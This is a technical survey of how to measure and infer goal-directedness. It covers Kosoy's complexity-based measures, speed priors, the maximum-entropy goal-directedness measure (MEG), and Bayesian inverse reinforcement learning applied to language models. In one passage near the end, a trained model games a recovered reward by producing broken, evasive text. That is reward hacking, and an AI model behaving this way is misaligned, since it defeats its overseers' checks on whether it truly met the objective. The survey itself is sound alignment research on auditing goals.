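A thermostat that only turns the heat on when it's too cold and off when it's warm enough has a policy of 2 bits, plus whatever overhead the language adds, so the upper limit keeps its score close to zero. A falling stone can't score more than the length of Newton's laws and its starting conditions, even if the observer describes it as minimizing the physical action. A machine with n internal states can be described by a table that lists the next state for each state and input. The table takes on the order of n log n bits, which limits the machine's score to that order. Kosoy leaves open whether such machines can reach scores proportional to n.

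*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* similarly defines an agent's "telos" as the complexity of its behavior minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to it. Human behavior may have little telos, because a list of evolved habits might describe it about as briefly as any utility function. Kosoy's first term is instead the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well. Suppose the corner robot also flashes a long, patternless series of lights as it drives. The lights make its behavior far more complex, but a robot without them reaches the corner just as well, so they don't raise the corner goal's score under Kosoy's measure.

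### Variants of the measure

Kosoy also defines two variants that use the share of policies instead of the simplest one:

g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ log2(1/share) − K(U, M) ]

g″(π) = log2 of the average of 1/share over all U and M.

The share is the probability that a policy drawn from a universal prior does at least as well as π. The average in g″ also uses a universal prior, which gives more weight to simple pairs of U and M. Up to a constant, g′ is the smallest of the three. The share includes the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, so it is at least about 2 to the minus that policy's length. g′ therefore can't be much larger than g. The average in g″ includes the best single pair, so g″ can't be much smaller than g′. Kosoy asks whether all three are equal up to a constant, and slightly prefers g because it is known to have policies whose scores come close to their full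 complexity.

The search correction applies directly to g′, with pairs of U and M in place of goals. If we draw a policy from the universal prior, the chance that g′ is c or more is at most 2^−c. A similar bound holds for any computable random process R, because the universal prior includes R with a weight of about 2^−K(R) or more. The chance that R produces a policy with a g′ of c or more is therefore at most about 2^(K(R) − c). For example, a process with a 100-bit program has at most about a one in a million chance of producing a policy that scores 120 or more.

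Kosoy conjectures the corresponding result for g, that the expected score of a randomly generated policy is at most about the complexity of the process that generates it. The argument for g′ doesn't prove this, because g may be larger than g′. If the conjecture is true, chance alone rarely produces a high score, so a high score is strong evidence that something selected or designed the policy.

### Inferring the utility function

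To find out which goal a policy has, Kosoy starts with the case where the observer already knows the agent's beliefs. The machine M then drops out of the search:

g₀(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ].

The candidate goals are the utility functions that reach the supremum or come close to it. *Relative Abstracted Agency* describes the inference as weighing how well the agent performs according to U against how complex U is.

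This rule avoids the sign problem, in which a goal and its opposite fit the same behavior equally well. If π does very well by U, it does very badly by −U, and almost every short program does at least as well by −U as π does, so −U scores below zero. But the rule achieves this only by giving credit for success, which is an assumption about the planner, so it cannot represent a system that reliably fails to achieve its goal.

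Under this assumption, the penalty favors the wrong goal for the robot with the faulty sensor. Against random moves, the goal "reach the corner and keep off black floor" has 171.7 bits of optimization power and takes 16 bits to state, for a net score of 155.7, while the plain corner goal has a net score of 136.1. The two-part code favored the wrong goal by the same margin.

Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be stable only for highly agentic policies. No utility function is the natural one to attribute to a rock, so measuring complexity in another language could easily change which one scores best. When g₀ is very high, the inferred goal should depend much less on the language.

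### Does an ideal agent have only one goal?

Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's goal is essentially unique. If the same policy is optimal under the universal prior for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, then the conjecture says that the two are locally equivalent. This means that for every history x, U₁ = αU₂ + β, with α > 0, on all histories that share a long enough beginning with x. Kosoy allowed α and β to vary across the space of histories because small changes in reward that happen only a limited number of times might not affect the optimal policy.

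A commenter asked why the relation had to be a straight line, since squaring a utility between 0 and 1 preserves the ranking of outcomes. Kosoy answered that squaring changes expected values. A sure utility of 0.5 beats a gamble with an even chance of 0.9 or 0, which is worth 0.45. After squaring, the sure option is worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.405, so the agent would choose the gamble instead.

The commenter also asked about Go, where rating some odd position at −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't change the winning strategy, so the utility function could vary in places that the best policy never visits. Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture false as stated. For any U₁, let U₂ be the same function except that it is zero after some action that the ideal agent never takes. That action is no more attractive under U₂, so the same policy is still the best, but the two functions are not equivalent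 after that action.

Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations, so that it can't reward or punish an action directly.
- Use instrumental reward functions, which concern the state of the environment and not the agent's own behavior.
- Compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can actually produce.
- Require the policy to be the best one even after actions it would never take.

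Kosoy doubted that the third repair would be enough for an AI system that has to act on the inferred goal, and didn't see how to extend the fourth to agents with finite scores.

Another commenter then found a counterexample to the first repair. The agent has two actions, a₁ and a₂, and sees one of two observations, o₁ or o₂. Let k be the number of times o₁ appears before the first o₂, and set

U₁ = 1 − 2^−k and U₂ = 1 − 3^−k.

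U₁ and U₂ depend only on observations and favor the longest possible unbroken run of o₁. The commenter constructs a universal language whose prior gives probability 3/4 to an environment in which a₁ always produces o₁ and a₂ always produces o₂. After n observations of o₁, taking a₁ has an expected U₁ of at least 1 − (5/8) × 2^−n, while taking a₂ has at most 1 − (6/8) × 2^−n. For U₂, the bounds are at least 1 − (1/2) × 3^−n for a₁ and at most 1 − (3/4) × 3^−n for a₂. The best policy under either function is therefore to take a₁ forever.

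But the two functions are not locally equivalent. Near the history that consists only of o₁, both approach 1, so α + β would have to equal 1. The equation then reduces to 2^−k = α × 3^−k, or α = (3/2)^k, which no single α satisfies for every large k.

Both functions give the agent the same goal, but they differ in how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the choice is between exactly one o₁ for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of an endless run of o₁ and a 40% chance of none. The gamble is worth 0.6 under both functions. The certain o₁ is worth 1/2 under U₁ and 2/3 under U₂, so an assistant would accept the gamble under U₁ and refuse it under U₂. The assistant can't learn which function is right by watching the agent take a₁ forever.

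The counterexample doesn't cover the agents Kosoy mainly had in mind, which have an infinite score. "Always take a₁" is a very short program, so its g₀ is close to zero. The commenter suspects that the same problem arises for agents with an infinite score, but notes that a concrete example is hard to construct because the policy would have to be uncomputable.

Kosoy's earlier version set a weaker condition. If two pairs of beliefs and utility function both give a policy a high enough score, then acting optimally for one pair should also be nearly optimal for the other. The utility functions could then differ in ways that hardly matter. Kosoy offered this as a reply to Armstrong's argument that preferences can't be deduced from behavior. When a commenter objected that it still didn't identify U, Kosoy replied that the aim was to produce behavior that serves the unknown U. Kosoy also thought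 that the formal statement was probably false but that another version might work.

Kosoy's larger plan is to build an AI system that infers a person's goals and pursues them better than the person can. Even if the uniqueness results hold, the utility function can probably be recovered exactly only as the score goes to infinity, and a person with an infinite score would already act ideally and need no help. For a person with a finite score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of better planning. To avoid this, Kosoy proposes giving the AI system an advantage the person lacks, such as hardware that runs the same computations faster or runs some that the person can't run at all.

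## Charging for computation as well as length

Counting bits ignores the work of turning a description into behavior. A single planner, of some fixed length c, can work out the best actions for any goal and for any beliefs about the environment that a program can compute. The complexity of an optimal policy π is therefore limited:

K(π) ≤ K(U, beliefs) + c.

This limit holds however hard the planning is, so program length does not measure how much computation it takes to get from the goal to the next action. That amount determines whether the goal is useful to someone describing the agent.

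An online discussion of goals as short descriptions uses round numbers for a player like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Recognizing checkmate takes about 100 bytes of machine code, training the player takes 50,000 bytes, and the trained network takes up a billion bytes. A commenter asked which of these is the player's complexity. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 50,000 bytes, because that measure ignores running time. The training program can spend a year on self-play and then run the resulting network.

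The commenter cared more about the algorithm that runs while the agent acts, for which the billion bytes matter. Given unlimited time and storage, one could train a reactive network on a googol (10^100) of a searching agent's answers until the two behaved alike, so program length can't distinguish an agent that searches from one that reacts. It can still distinguish both from a lookup table, because on a larger chessboard the search program stays the same length while the table needs an entry for every new position.

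### Putting a price on time

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of [ |p| + log2 t(p) ].

Here |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it runs. Finding an n-bit answer by trying every possibility takes about 2^n steps, which the logarithm turns into n bits, the same amount that writing the answer into the program would add. Another measure, KT, penalizes running time more heavily by adding the number of steps itself. One can also fix a time limit t in advance and take the shortest program that finishes within it. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, write the length of that program as K^t.

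*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) turns the trade-off between length and time into a prior probability. It uses a search procedure called FAST, which runs in phases. In phase i, every program p of length up to i gets 2^(i − |p|) steps, so it finishes if its length plus the logarithm of its running time t(p) is at most i. Each program that prints the record x in phase i then adds 2^−i × 2^−|p| to the prior probability of x. Length therefore counts twice, once through the phase number and once directly. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that each program contributes 2^(−2|p|) / t(p) in total, up to a constant factor. It proposes a variant in which each program contributes 2^−|p| / t(p), which matches Kt.

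Suppose the corner robot makes 16 trips to its charger across a cluttered room, starting from different tiles. Each trip takes 25 moves, and there is only one shortest route. Three programs can print all 400 moves, given the floor map and the starting tiles:

- A brute-force planner with the goal "reach the charger" takes 60 bits. It tries all 4^25 = 2^50 sequences of 25 moves, so at one step per sequence the 16 trips take 2^54 steps.
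- A reactive rule, which gives a turn for each kind of obstacle, takes 90 bits and 2^12 steps.
- A list of the moves takes 800 bits, plus 10 for the instruction to print it, and 2^10 steps.

| Program | Length | Kt (length + log time) | KT (length + time) | Schmidhuber's prior (2 × length + log time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force planner | 60 | 114 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 174 |
| Reactive rule | 90 | 102 | 4,186 | 192 |
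| List of moves | 810 | 820 | 1,834 | 1,630 |

By length alone, the goal is 30 bits shorter than the reactive rule, which gives it odds of about a billion to one. Under Kt, the rule is ahead by 12 bits, or about 4,000 to one. Schmidhuber's prior puts the goal ahead again, by 18 bits. Under KT, the list scores best, because KT adds a bit for every step and any serious planning adds more bits than copying out the moves.

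Apart from KT, the measures differ only in how many bits they add each time the running time doubles. Plain length adds 0 and Kt adds 1. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, so it ranks programs as if it added half a bit. If the number of bits added is a, the planner's total is 60 + 54a bits and the reactive rule's is 90 + 12a. The goal therefore gives the lower total if a is below 30/42, or about 0.71.

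The result also depends on whether the observer thinks of an efficient planner. A planner that first marks each tile with its distance from the charger might need 82 bits of code but only 2^14 steps. Its Kt would be 96 bits, less than the reactive rule's. An observer who knew only the brute-force planner would wrongly classify this robot as a device.

Under Kt, planning for a goal is worthwhile only if the goal is reused. For a single trip, the list scores about 66 bits and the brute-force planner 110, since searching for 25 moves adds exactly as many bits as writing them down. For two trips, the list scores about 117 bits and the planner only 111, because the second search doubles the running time, which adds just one bit.

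In chess, a logarithmic penalty for time is very small. A program that plays perfectly by exhaustive search needs the 100 bytes that recognize checkmate and perhaps 100 more, or 1,600 bits in total. By a common estimate there are about 10^120 possible games, so the search time adds 400 bits. Training takes 400,000 bits of code, and running it for a year at 10^15 steps per second adds only 75. Kt is therefore about 200 times higher for training than for exhaustive search, although no computer could ever finish the search.

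If we accept any program that plays at least as well as the trained player, exhaustive search has the lowest total complexity until each doubling of running time adds about 1,200 bits. Above that penalty, the training program has the lowest total. Writing out the network takes 8 billion bits, and using it for a game might take 2^40 steps, so the written-out network has the lowest total only when the penalty exceeds about 230 million bits per doubling. We can't answer the commenter's question about the player's complexity without first choosing a penalty.

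### Predicting and computing with speed priors

A prior that discounts slow programs must predict well to be a good basis for attributing goals. Filan, Hutter and Leike showed mathematically that their prior does so for behavior that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the record's length. If the behavior is deterministic, the number of errors the prior makes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the behavior involves chance, the prior's expected loss over n steps exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities by at most an amount on the order of √(n log n).

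Filan and colleagues prove only the result without chance for Schmidhuber's prior, and they suspect that the result with chance fails. Their proof breaks down in that case because the prior counts every bit twice, including the bits that record random events. For a robot that makes random errors, this doubles the deviation term as well as the goal, whereas the squared weight that Orseau and colleagues proposed doubles only the goal.

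Both priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but neither is practical. FAST would need about 10^33 steps to find the reactive rule, which finishes in phase 102. Computing Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the record, and computing the variant takes doubly exponential time. The variant takes longer because many long programs run quickly, and together they can hold a large share of its probability. After k phases, unfinished programs can still contribute about 2/k to the variant's total, but only 2^−k to the total for Schmidhuber's prior.

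No polynomial-time program can closely approximate either prior. For the variant, this can be proved by contradiction. Suppose such a program existed, and a robot ran it before each move and then made whichever move the program gave the lower probability. The robot's behavior would take only polynomial time to generate, so the prior, and therefore the program, would predict it with few errors. But every one of the program's predictions would be wrong.

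The measures are also hard to compute. An exponential-time algorithm can decide whether the Kt of a record is below a given number, but whether a polynomial-time algorithm could do it is a long-standing open problem, according to Goldberg and colleagues. They also point out that symmetry of information, a basic property of Kolmogorov complexity, need not hold under time limits. Here, symmetry means that knowing the goal shortens the description of the behavior by about as many bits as knowing the behavior shortens the description of the goal. Without it, a goal that makes behavior easy to describe may still be very hard to find from the behavior.

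### Kosoy's bounded measure

Kt combines all computation into one running time. Kosoy's measure C separates the work of building an agent from the work of running it. It treats a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states that reads one observation at a time and gives probabilities for the next action. A circuit of logic gates carries out each step, and a program writes the circuit. The measure has five costs:

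- Description: the length of the program.
- Running time: the number of gates in the circuit.
- Running space: the depth of the circuit or the number of bits needed to store the internal state, whichever is larger.
- Precomputation time: how long the program takes to write the circuit.
- Precomputation space: how much memory the program uses.

C is a weighted sum of the five terms, using the logarithms of the two times. Kosoy suggests fixing the weight on description at 1 and allows other weights to be zero. For a trained system, precomputation is the training, and the circuit is the finished network. Goldberg and colleagues describe a small circuit as a compressed table that can return any single entry without producing the rest. An agent needs this kind of access because it has to choose a move only for its current position.

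Memory has a large effect on the chess player's C value, because C doesn't take the logarithm of space. Training has to store 8 billion bits of weights. If C counted a bit of memory the same as a bit of code, the trained player's C value would be at least as high as that of a list of its weights. If C counted a bit of memory as a millionth of a bit of code, the memory would add only 8,000 bits to the 400,000 for the training code.

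Kosoy uses C to define goal-directed intelligence. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ0 ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

ζ0 is a reference prior that gives each environment a weight proportional to 2^−C. D(ζ0 ‖ ζ) is the relative entropy, which here measures in bits how far the agent's beliefs are from the reference prior. If the beliefs include ζ0 as one possibility with probability 2^−m, this term is at most m bits. Beliefs that leave no room for ζ0 can make it infinite, which rules out the dogmatic beliefs that could justify any behavior.

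Suppose the penalties for computation are large enough to rule out exhaustive search in chess. If, with these penalties included, the goal has a complexity of 800 bits, the beliefs have 2,000, and every policy that plays as well has at least 400,000, then the player's goal-directed intelligence is at least 397,200 bits. The contrived utility function has a complexity of about 400,000 bits, so it again gives a score of about zero or less. A high score is possible because finding good moves can take far more computation than recognizing a win or simulating the game.

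Increasing the penalty on computation lowers a policy's score by at most a constant. Kosoy interprets this to mean that an agent that is very smart when computation is penalized lightly is still smart when it is penalized heavily. A policy has an infinite score if no finite machine does as well as it does, and Kosoy calls such a policy perfectly goal-directed. One question Kosoy left open is how hard it is to compute g for a given policy.

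### A strong optimizer with a low score

A commenter on Kosoy's unbounded measure described a policy that optimizes strongly but gets a low score. The policy is a computable approximation of the ideal agent for some goal U, with a setting n that controls its accuracy. Its program needs a fixed number of bits, c, for the general method, plus K(U) bits for the goal and a description of n. That description can be very short even when n is very large. For example, n could be A(k, k), where A is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, but describing A(k, k) takes only about log2(k) bits.

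With n = A(k, k), the policy comes extremely close to ideal play, and its program takes only c + K(U) + log2(k) bits. The measure takes the highest score over all goals, so the commenter had to show that no other goal gives a high one:

1. If the other goal is no more than c bits simpler than U, the score can't exceed 2c + log2(k), because the policy itself is one of the policies that do at least as well as it does.
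2. If the other goal is simpler than that, the commenter assumes that the same method, aimed at the other goal, serves it at least as well as the original policy does. The score is then at most c + log2(k).

The commenter offered this as a heuristic argument, not a proof, because the assumption in the second case may fail for some goals.

Kosoy replied that this known problem was why the unbounded measure was called a toy model, and suggested C as a replacement. A policy that runs for A(4, 2) steps has a very short program, but with a weight of 1 its running time alone adds about 65,536 bits. The policy can then get a high score if no policy with a lower total bit count does as well.

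Kosoy doesn't regard C as the final answer either. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of this research program, notes that priors with resource limits, such as the speed prior, usually lead to agents that are computable but far too slow. Ad hoc limits work badly, perhaps because they are unrelated to how the language builds complicated hypotheses out of simple ones. Kosoy proposes looking for a "frugal universal prior" that favors simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world, and contains only hypotheses for which finding a good policy is feasible. Kosoy also suggests that deep learning may already use such a prior.

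### Degenerate pairs survive the time charge

Kosoy's measure assumes that the system is good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether penalizing computation time could help an observer who doesn't assume this and must infer a planner p and a reward function R together. The penalty seems promising because the greedy planner with the contrived reward R_π does a lot of redundant work. For each action the planner considers, the reward function reruns the whole policy to check whether the action matches the policy's choice.

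They define the complexity of a pair as the length of the planner's code plus the length of the reward's code, plus either the running time of the planner on that reward (KT) or the logarithm of that time (Kt). Their Proposition 10 shows that the three degenerate pairs remain among the least complex. The proof is immediate for the indifferent planner with a zero reward, because that planner ignores its input and so takes about as long to run as the policy.

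The greedy planner needs a trick, which works only if planners may read the source code of the reward function. The trick uses two wrappers:

- W takes the code of a policy and turns it into the code of the contrived reward function for that policy.
- W′ takes the code of the greedy planner and adds a check at the start. If the reward's code has the form W(policy), W′ extracts the policy, runs it once and returns its action. If not, it runs the greedy planner as usual.

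The wrapped planner always returns the same action as the greedy planner, but on the contrived reward it is almost as fast as the policy. The anti-greedy pair works the same way. The proof is only a sketch, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect that similar tricks would defeat many other complexity measures.

Whether a planner can read source code matters little under Kt but a lot under KT. Suppose a planner can only query the reward of each action. With four directions, the greedy planner runs the robot's reactive rule four times, which adds 2 bits under Kt. Even a million possible actions would add only about 20. Under KT, four runs raise the total from 4,186 to about 16,500, and a million actions would multiply the running time by a million. If planners could not read source code, the greedy and anti-greedy pairs would therefore have high totals under KT, while the indifferent pair's total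 would stay low because its planner never uses the reward.

Counting computation time can even favor degenerate pairs over the sensible one, because a sensible planner needs time to plan. In the charger example, the shortest program contained the goal, so degenerate pairs could be at most a few bits shorter than the sensible one. Under Kt, the indifferent planner can contain the reactive rule and score about 102 bits, while the brute-force planner with the charger goal scores 114.

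### Whose computer sets the price

An observer could set the penalty for computation time according to their own computing power. Orseau and colleagues mention a prior that depends on the observer's computational limits and background knowledge. Under such a prior, two people watching the same robot could reach different conclusions because one of them has a faster computer. This makes sense if, as Dennett holds, the purpose of attributing a goal is to help the observer predict. But if the goal is supposed to be a fact about the robot, it is odd that it could change when the observer gets a faster computer.

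Setting the penalty for computation according to the system's resources avoids that result. At a billion steps per second, the brute-force planner would need about 208 days for the 16 trips. If the robot's processor runs at that speed and the robot finished within an hour, it didn't plan that way. The planner that marks distances needs only about 16 microseconds, so the robot could have used it. However, the observer needs to know about the robot's hardware, which the record of its moves doesn't reveal. A trained system also has two limits on computation, one for the computers that trained it and one for the machine that runs it, which is one reason to keep Kosoy's penalties separate.

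Levin's measure gives the logarithm of running time a weight of 1. This is natural for someone searching through all programs, because one more bit of length doubles the number of programs to search, and one more doubling of time doubles the work of running each of them. But the time penalty still depends on the machine. Universal machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, and a slowdown that squares the running time doubles its logarithm. Unlike the invariance constant, this difference grows with the length of the computation. Orseau and colleagues note that a speed prior greatly weakens the invariance theorem.

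This is enough to change the answer in the charger example. Schmidhuber's prior is equivalent to a penalty of half a bit per doubling of running time, which is below the threshold of 0.71, so the brute-force planner beats the reactive rule. On a machine that squares every running time, the same prior is equivalent to a penalty of 1 bit per doubling on the original machine, so the reactive rule wins.

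## Estimating compression by a goal in trained agents

Nobody can calculate exact complexities, so to estimate how well a goal compresses a trained agent's behavior, researchers choose a limited class of goals, a model of the agent's errors, and a baseline that uses no goal. They then measure how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than the baseline does. These methods differ most in what they use as a proxy for the goal's simplicity.

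### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict it. To find out what a utility function U predicts, they consider every level of expected utility that an agent could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, so the prediction assumes nothing except U and a degree of competence. In a grid world these policies have Boltzmann noise, with a parameter β for reliability. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is then

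MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

E_π is the average over runs of the agent, π_β(a_t | s_t) is the fitted policy's probability of the agent's action at step t, and |A| is the number of available actions. Each term is how many fewer nats are needed to encode one action using the goal than if all actions were treated as equally likely.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting policy has β = ln 2 and also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's choice is −0.50 under the fitted policy and −0.69 under a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

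A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could fix this by making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

When the observer has a particular utility function in mind, the algorithm works like this:

1. Start with some value of β.
2. Work backward from the last step to find the value of each action, Q_β(s, a) = E[ U + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_β(s′, a′)) ], where the sum covers the next actions a′.
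3. Give each action a probability proportional to exp(β Q_β(s, a)).
4. Raise β if the agent earns more utility than this fitted policy, and lower it if the agent earns less.
5. Repeat until the two earn the same, then calculate MEG.

The score has a single peak in β, so this procedure finds the best β. When the observer doesn't know the utility function, a neural network takes its place, and each round also adjusts the network to give more utility to states that the agent visits more often than the fitted policy does. This search can stop before it reaches the maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

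MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent one extra square upward with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They scored optimal agents for goal regions of one to four squares, and agents that act at random with probability ε. The table gives some of the results, in nats per run.

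| Agent | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best reward the network found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The network's scores stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better. In the first row, the network scores lower than the environment's reward. A network of this size can represent any reward on 40 squares, so the search must have missed the best reward.

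The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 when the agent errs on a tenth of its moves probably comes from the noise model. The fit uses the β at which the fitted policy earns as much as the agent. A few random steps near a cliff lose many points, and Boltzmann noise can match that loss only by making the fitted policy unreliable everywhere. If the observer instead assumed occasional random errors, as Orseau and colleagues do, an agent that takes the best of four directions 90% of the time would save about 69% as much as a perfect one, or roughly 26 nats. The network reached 26.1 nats with Boltzmann noise, presumably by finding a reward under which such errors lose few points.

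### Adding the length of the goal

MEG adds no bits for stating the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any such measure needs a way to exclude contrived utility functions, and they do this by limiting what the utility can depend on. If it can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. Restricting it to states excludes most contrived functions. But in a grid without wind, a heavy penalty on every square off the agent's path would still make almost any direct route the best one.

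To account for the goal's length, an observer can multiply MEG by the number of recorded trials, convert the result to bits and subtract the bits needed to describe the goal. Only three utility functions matter for the mouse (for cheese, against it, or indifferent), so specifying one takes 1.6 bits. Specifying β takes about another ½ log2(n) bits for n trials. Attributing the goal to the mouse then saves bits overall after 3 trials if it always gets the cheese, and after 13 if it gets the cheese 80% of the time.

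In CliffWorld, the number of runs it takes for a goal to save more bits than its description uses depends on how the observer writes the goal down. A code that names the goal square, the two ends of the cliff and three reward values of 5 bits each takes about 31 bits. For the optimal agent with one goal square, the goal saves 54.5 bits per run, so a single run is enough. At ε = 0.1 it takes about nine runs, and at ε = 0.5 more than a hundred.

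The result is very different if we count the bits needed to write out the network. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the standard estimate that a model's description length is proportional to its number of parameters times the bits stored for each. MacDermott and colleagues used one hidden layer of 256 units. With one input per square, that makes 10,753 parameters, or about 344,000 bits at 32 bits each. It would take about 6,700 runs for the savings to offset this. A table that lists one move for each of the 40 squares takes only 80 bits and predicts a deterministic agent perfectly.

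The 31-bit goal is shorter than this table, but the network is much longer. Listing the network's output for each square at 3 bits per value would still take 120 bits. An unstructured reward function therefore can't compress behavior in one fixed grid. It could compress behavior across many grids, because moving the cliff changes the table of moves but not the goal.

Counting the goal's length could also change which goal scores best. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG is at least as high for the intermediate outcome. For example, an agent that pursues something next week scores at least as high for tomorrow, if it can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow. The proof builds a utility function for tomorrow by averaging next week's utility over what might happen in between. Writing out that function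 can take far more bits than writing "be there next week", so the distant goal can score higher once length is included.

### Sparse rewards as simple goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how likely a policy is to arise when someone picks a reward function at random and trains an agent on it. They compare three ways of drawing a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling picks every action at random.
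- Uniform reward sampling gives every transition between states a random reward from −1 to 1 and takes a near-optimal policy for the result.
- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but rewards only some of the transitions.

A policy's goal-directedness G is the probability of generating it by one method divided by the probability of generating it by a less goal-directed method. To estimate G without calculating these probabilities, Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, Bayes's rule gives G = p/(1 − p). For example, p = 0.9 gives G = 9, which corresponds to about 3.2 bits.

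This ratio includes the length of the goal's description, because it averages over reward functions instead of picking the best one. If only one in a thousand random reward functions leads to a policy, the policy's probability is reduced by a factor of a thousand, as if the observer had used about 10 bits to name the goal.

Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity, but a sparse reward can take more bits to describe than a dense one. CliffWorld's reward is nonzero on every square and takes about 31 bits to describe. A reward on five arbitrary states out of 500 is very sparse, but naming the states alone takes 38 bits. Xu and Rivera suggest that some notion of compressibility could replace sparsity.

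The first tests used 10,000 random decision problems with 10 states and 4 actions. The classifiers could tell optimal policies from random ones, mostly by how often a policy stayed in the same state forever. They failed to separate sparse from ordinary rewards, possibly because the number of transitions rewarded by a "sparse" function was spread evenly between one and all of them, so about half of these functions rewarded most transitions. In less structured problems, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all policies, so an observer learns almost nothing from the fact that a policy is optimal for some reward function, and G is close to 1 for every policy.

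The next test used Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on rewards for 1% of the states and 50 on rewards for all of them, and classifiers could tell the two groups apart. They then scrambled 70 to 80 actions in other policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings hardly changed, which suggested to them that the classifiers were measuring how often a policy stays in place. They describe these tests as inconclusive.

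### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a probability for every candidate reward function. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) gives a compact form for a goal g and a recorded run τ:

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) × exp( Σ_t r_g(s_t, a_t) − log Z_g ).

The prior p(g) serves as a proxy for simplicity. The sum is the reward that the run earns under g, and Z_g adds up the exponentiated reward over all possible runs. Because of Z_g, a goal gains support only if the run earns more reward under it than other runs would. Otherwise, a goal that gave ten points for every step, whatever the agent did, would look like an excellent explanation. Z_g is hard to estimate, so the method trains a network to approximate the posterior directly.

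The formula also assumes a noise model, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two common choices. A Boltzmann-rational agent rates each action as if it will act perfectly afterward. In the soft version, which MEG uses, the agent's ratings account for its later randomness, so it prefers states that leave many good moves open.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in an evolutionary search for a reward function that fits expert behavior. The paper tests this method on simulated robots, instruction-following games and Android apps. Each reward function is written as executable code, so an observer could count its length directly. A natural prior for such goals would be 2 to the minus the program's length.

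In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the Bayesian method to language models. They trained models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. For each prompt, they compared a short completion from the trained model with one from the original. Their reward function multiplies numerical features of the text by a list of weights, and the probability that the trained model wrote a completion rises with the completion's reward. The prior on the weights is a bell curve centered on zero, so a weight twice as large takes four times as many extra bits to encode. This favors small weights but not short lists of weights.

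The fitting procedure maximizes the log probability of the pairs minus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. This divergence acts as the goal's length, so the method counts the bits that MEG leaves out. With no goal, each pair takes 1 bit to encode.

On a second task, helpfulness, the recovered reward picked the right completion 72.9% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. If the reward's probabilities are accurate, this saves at least 0.16 bits per pair. The reward has one weight for each of the model's 4,096 features. At half of log2(n) bits per weight, it might need about 230,000 pairs before it compressed anything. The weights probably take fewer bits than that, because those that stay near zero take few bits under this prior.

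Bou and colleagues split the toxicity data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed steadily. This alone doesn't show that the reward is right, since a wrong model can also become confident, but they also tested the recovered reward by using it to train the original model. The model learned to game the first round's reward with broken, evasive text. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

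This is good evidence that the reward is useful. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a weighted sum fitted to these pairs is an ordinary classifier that tells two models' writing apart. It would work even if the trained model had only learned to avoid certain words. Some reward functions also can't be told apart, however many pairs an observer collects.

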